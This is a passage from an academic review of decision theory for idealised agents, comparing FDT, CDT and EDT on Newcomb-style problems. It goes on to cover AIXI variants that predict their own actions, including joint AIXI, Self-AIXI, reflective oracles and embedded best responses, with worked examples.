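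Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it do better. They regard Newcomb's problem as a fair test because the predictor, like the one in Sjölander's model, responds to what agents will choose, not how they choose. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist can call the problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He adds that FDT looks better than CDT if we count the situations that agents get into, but worse if we compare agents already in the same situation.

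Being good at predicting others can also be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, in which a human and an agent that reasons about its algorithm's output each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict his choice and adapt to it, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9.

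Schwarz suggests that a designer who wants successful agents should keep CDT and change what the agents care about. In his version of the twin case, both prisoners serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If the twin stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. So she can stay silent while following CDT. A commenter objects that this proposal confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. The proposal also doesn't help a selfish agent, or one in Newcomb's problem, although Schwarz thinks that problems like Newcomb's practically never arise.

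Schwarz also considers a case, prompted by another of the commenters' examples, that is harder to dismiss. Three pilots have the same data and decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree. Such a disagreement probably means that something is wrong with one of them, in which case it is best to divert. CDT therefore seems to recommend that each pilot vote to divert, even on a normal flight. Schwarz finds this perplexing at first glance and notes that the case would be relatively easy to set up. Making the pilots care more about one another would not help, since they already want the same thing.

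## Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

Functional decision theory requires an agent to know which parts of the world depend on its algorithm's output, and nobody has a general method for finding out. An agent might instead learn this from experience, and several researchers have modified AIXI with that aim. The original AIXI predicts only percepts and takes its actions as inputs. The new versions predict actions and percepts together, so each hypothesis describes a whole world that includes the agent and assigns probabilities to both its actions and its percepts. When the agent supposes that it takes some action, the hypotheses that gave that action a higher probability gain weight relative to the others, so the action becomes evidence about the world.

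For example, take Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma again. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: either each player cooperates with 90% probability, or each defects with 90% probability. Under either hypothesis, the two moves are independent.

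| | Chance that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates | Same chance if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action is only an input | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Action is also evidence | 82% | 18% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

In the second row, when the agent supposes that it cooperates, its confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. The chance that the other player cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The agent now prefers to cooperate, even though neither player's move affects the other's.

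### Two evidential theories and one causal theory

An agent like AIXI makes a long series of choices, and EDT does not say how much of that series should count as evidence. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter found two natural answers for EDT and one for CDT in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. In their model, a hidden state of the world influences both the agent's actions and its percepts. All their agents treat past actions as evidence about this state. They differ over actions that the agent is still considering:

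- **Action-evidential:** the agent conditions on its next action only.
- **Policy-evidential:** the agent conditions on its whole plan for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.
- **Causal:** the agent intervenes on its next action. Intervening on the whole plan would give the same prediction of the next percept, because interventions on later actions provide no evidence about earlier events.

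The two evidential theories disagree in a longer version of the case in which a parasite makes people enjoy petting cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent has no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

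In another example, the agent can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent would rather not look, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, but they may differ in how much they would pay to avoid looking. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable, the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and looking is not itself evidence of either. Without looking, both agents would take one box and expect $990,000. If it looks, the action-evidential agent expects to find the box full half the time and would take both boxes, for an average of $501,000. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the box is empty, so it expects only $11,000 if it looks. The first would therefore pay up to $489,000 not to look, and the second up to $979,000. A causal agent takes both boxes anyway, so it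 doesn't care whether it looks.

A causal agent's choices also depend on how its model divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. A modeller can remove the hidden state and treat everything it explained as chance without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent starts to behave like the action-evidential one. This helps to explain why most designs that predict actions and percepts together are evidential. A sequence predictor supplies the probabilities that EDT needs, but not the division between hidden state and chance that CDT also requires.

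Everitt, Leike and Hutter judge the theories by how much the agent wins, which for them means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and petting the kitten in the parasite problem. By this standard, which a two-boxer would reject, CDT fails in the first problem and EDT fails in the second, and they conclude that neither is the final answer.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. After a history h and an action a, it gives the next percept e the probability

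P(e | h, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(h, a) × νᵢ(e | h, a)

Here νᵢ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and wᵢ(h, a) is its weight after the agent updates on h and a. This weight is proportional to the prior weight of νᵢ times the probability νᵢ assigns to everything in h and a, including the agent's own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this update raises the weight of the first hypothesis from 50% to 90%. Joint AIXI plans ahead as AIXI does but uses these probabilities, which makes it a kind of action-evidential agent.

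Joint AIXI's hypotheses do not include joint AIXI itself, because choosing its actions takes more computing power than any of its hypotheses has. The usual proof that its predictions will become accurate therefore does not apply, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept that follows is a copy of it. An adaptation of an earlier theorem about sequence prediction proves that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. The probability it gives to the correct percept repeatedly falls below some fixed level less than 1, and the probability it gives to the whole record of percepts shrinks towards zero. The original AIXI avoids this problem because one of its programs copies the action, and this program keeps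 its share of the weight whatever the actions are.

Normalisation solves the problem in this environment. The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Normalising divides each probability by their total. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Dividing by the total would not have removed a lasting belief in the wrong percept, so the missing probability in the copying environment must have been on the sequence ending. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but this is an open question.

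Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that updates its weights only on percepts. It gives every record of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, up to a constant factor, so it can learn the copying environment. But the agent's actions no longer shift weight between hypotheses, and that shift was the reason for predicting them. An action can still be evidence within a single hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe the mixture as one that gives some weight to both CDT and EDT but evaluates them by CDT's standards.

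The proof of the negative theorem shows only that troublesome sequences exist, and these sequences are uncomputable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce one. Researchers had generally assumed that this design fails, but Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

Giving joint AIXI's hypotheses more computing power would still leave the agent out of them, because an agent that plans over more powerful hypotheses needs even more power itself. A reflective oracle avoids this regress. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device, such as "Is this machine more than 50% likely to output 1?" If the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random.

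The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes would make it output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

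Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle in 2015 to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach. An ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle more closely the longer it runs, so reflective AIXI is in one respect easier to compute than AIXI, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

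Reflective AIXI can therefore consider a predictor that works out what reflective AIXI will do, but this does not make its own action evidence about the forecast. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, still class reflective AIXI as decoupled, meaning that it models its policy as separate from the world. Its choice in Newcomb's problem would depend on where its hypotheses let the action take effect, as with the original AIXI.

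Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions, but it keeps two separate sets of beliefs. It updates its beliefs about the environment on percepts and its beliefs about its own policy on actions. At each step it picks the action that looks best, assuming that it will later act as it predicts. It can learn that it always chooses this way and then expect to continue, so looking one step ahead can come to resemble planning for a whole lifetime.

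Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions, including that the set of policies it considers contains its own. They gave no example of such a set, but reflective oracles can provide one.

Self-AIXI's two sets of beliefs are separate, so it learns nothing about another player from its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it would give a weight of one quarter to each combination of its own tendency and the other player's. If it supposed that it cooperates, it would still give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating, so it would defect.

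### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines joint prediction with a reflective oracle and one-step planning. The agent conditions on its history and each possible next action in turn, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It predicts its later actions rather than planning them.

An agent benefits from predicting its own actions when something might interfere with it. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

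The disadvantage is that the agent may distrust itself without good reason. In an example that Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could either swim or let itself sink. An agent that plans the whole sequence chooses to jump in and then swim, whereas Wyeth's agent has to predict which it would do. Suppose that reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. Wyeth's agent then jumps only if it is more than 90% sure that it would swim, and if it never jumps, it may never learn whether it would.

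An agent that trusts its own plans would be easy to build, but it could not allow for radiation that changes what it does. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is inherent. He also uses the example to criticise the proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof requires the agent's beliefs to be "reasonable off-policy", and he argues that in this case the requirement amounts to assuming the agent already knows it would swim.

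Wyeth offered a theorem with a clearer assumption. According to the theorem, an agent that is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule in a given deterministic environment will do nearly as well there as the best possible plan. He has since added a note to the post saying that the theorem is currently broken, because the proof does not account for agents that underestimate the value of actions they do not take, as the swimmer does when it stays on the island. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the result, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The agent is still well defined, but Wyeth has not shown that trusting itself in this way is enough for it to choose well.

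### Cooperation between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that interact with others like themselves. They call each hypothesis a universe because it includes the agent. An embedded best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the agent predicts each percept from its history and latest action, updating its beliefs about universes on both. To evaluate a policy, the agent replaces its prediction of its own actions with that policy. It can therefore still suppose any action, as CDT and AIXI can, but it also treats the action as evidence about the universe.

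They measure how strongly a universe links the agent to its environment by

log₂ [w(policy and environment) / (w(policy) × w(environment))]

where w is the prior probability. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each universe has a probability of one half, as do its policy and its environment taken separately. The measure is therefore log₂ 2, or one bit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if it is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. They also prove that a universal prior, which favours short programs, always links agents to their environments on average, because a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

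The paper's main result on cooperation concerns repeated games. If an agent's beliefs give enough weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself, its predictions become accurate. Such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", or come arbitrarily close to one. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Twins can cooperate in this kind of equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory allows only defection.

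This shows that cooperation between similar agents can be stable, but not that they will cooperate. The outcome depends on what each agent believes would happen if it defected, and an agent that never defects gets no direct evidence about that.

The evidence that supports cooperation can also weaken over repeated rounds. If both players in the example cooperate in the first round, the agent becomes almost 99% confident that they both tend to cooperate. It then assigns an 82% probability to the other player cooperating in the second round even if it defects itself. Counting only that round, defecting is worth 2.64 and cooperating about 1.80, so it defects. The agent has already learned its own tendency, so one surprising action barely changes its beliefs. The usual evidential defence of smoking relies on the same reasoning. Cooperation can last longer if the agent believes that a single deterministic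 program produces both moves, because it then expects the other player to defect whenever it does.

Wyeth disagrees with Meulemans and colleagues about how much joint beliefs matter. He shows that with reflective oracles, the joint beliefs of his agent and the separate beliefs of Self-AIXI give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. He concludes that the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference. Meulemans and colleagues consider Self-AIXI fundamentally decoupled and attribute new kinds of cooperation to the difference between joint and separate beliefs. Wyeth's point is good for long histories, in which the evidence can outweigh a constant factor, but in a single round that factor can decide what the agent does. In the example, joint and separate beliefs differ by less than a factor of three in the probability they give any pair of moves, but the agent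 with joint beliefs cooperates and the one with separate beliefs defects.

### A predictor that reads the policy

AIXI cannot represent rewards that depend on how likely it was to choose an action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that can, though it is not a version of AIXI. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case. For example, if one slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, the agent plays the second.

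In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5, which is pure guessing, and 1. We can work out the best policy as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with a probability of p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α).
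2. The opaque box is therefore worth 10 times this probability on average, whichever choice the agent makes.
3. The agent also takes the $1 with a probability of 1 − p.
4. Adding these together gives an expected reward of p × (20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The reward rises with p when 20α exceeds 11, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy is above 55%. Below 55%, two-boxing is best, and at exactly 55% every policy earns $5.50. Always one-boxing earns $10 with a perfect predictor and $5 with one that guesses, while always two-boxing earns $1 and $6. The threshold matches Lewis's general formula, (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here one tenth.

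Aryal and colleagues report that, averaged over 1,000 episodes, their simulated agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the best possible reward. They report no simulations of CDT or EDT in this problem and compare their agent with them only by argument. They say that a CDT agent would take both boxes and lose the large prize when the predictor is accurate enough. They grant that an EDT agent would also take one box, but argue that it would do so for the wrong reason and could choose badly in similar cases. Their claim that the agent outperforms classical decision theories in Newcomb's problem therefore applies only to CDT.

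The experiment also provides little evidence about infra-Bayesian reasoning. The agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and no unknown probabilities to guard against. It one-boxes because the formula it was given makes the forecast depend on its policy. A causal decision theorist would also accept this formula if she could set her policy before the forecast.

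### What each design assumes about the predictor

| Design | Is a supposed action evidence about the forecast? | What the design assumes about the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential EDT | Yes | The agent knows how forecasts and actions are correlated, and the predictor can be wrong |
| Sequential CDT | No | The same, but the forecast stays fixed when the agent supposes an action |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | A program can generate the forecasts and the agent's actions together |
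| Reflective AIXI | No | The predictor may use the same oracle as the agent |
| Self-AIXI | No | What the predictor does is initially independent of the agent's policy |
| Wyeth's agent | Yes | The predictor may use the same oracle, and its forecasts may be correlated with the agent's actions |
| Embedded best response | Yes | For accurate predictions, the agent's beliefs must give weight to the actual universe, including the predictor |
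| Infra-Bayesian agent | The forecast depends on the policy | The predictor reads the policy with a known accuracy |

Sequential EDT requires the predictor to be fallible, because every action must have positive probability in every hidden state for the agent to condition on it. No program can work out exactly what joint AIXI will do, so joint AIXI's assumption fails if the predictor does this.

Joint prediction could help an agent that has watched a predictor correctly forecast the choices of a thousand others. AIXI would have little reason to infer that the predictor can forecast AIXI's choice too. An agent that predicts its own actions can consider a universe in which the same rule connects everyone's choices, including its own, to the forecasts. This universe is simpler than one in which the agent is an exception, so supposing that it one-boxes would raise the agent's confidence that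 the box is full.

The inference is less reliable if the agent has read its own source code and is nearly certain that it will take both boxes. Taking only one box might then mainly be evidence that its hardware has failed, as in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example. Wyeth points out that his agent never gives a finite history a probability of exactly zero, so the calculation is always defined. He leaves open what happens as the probability of an action approaches zero.
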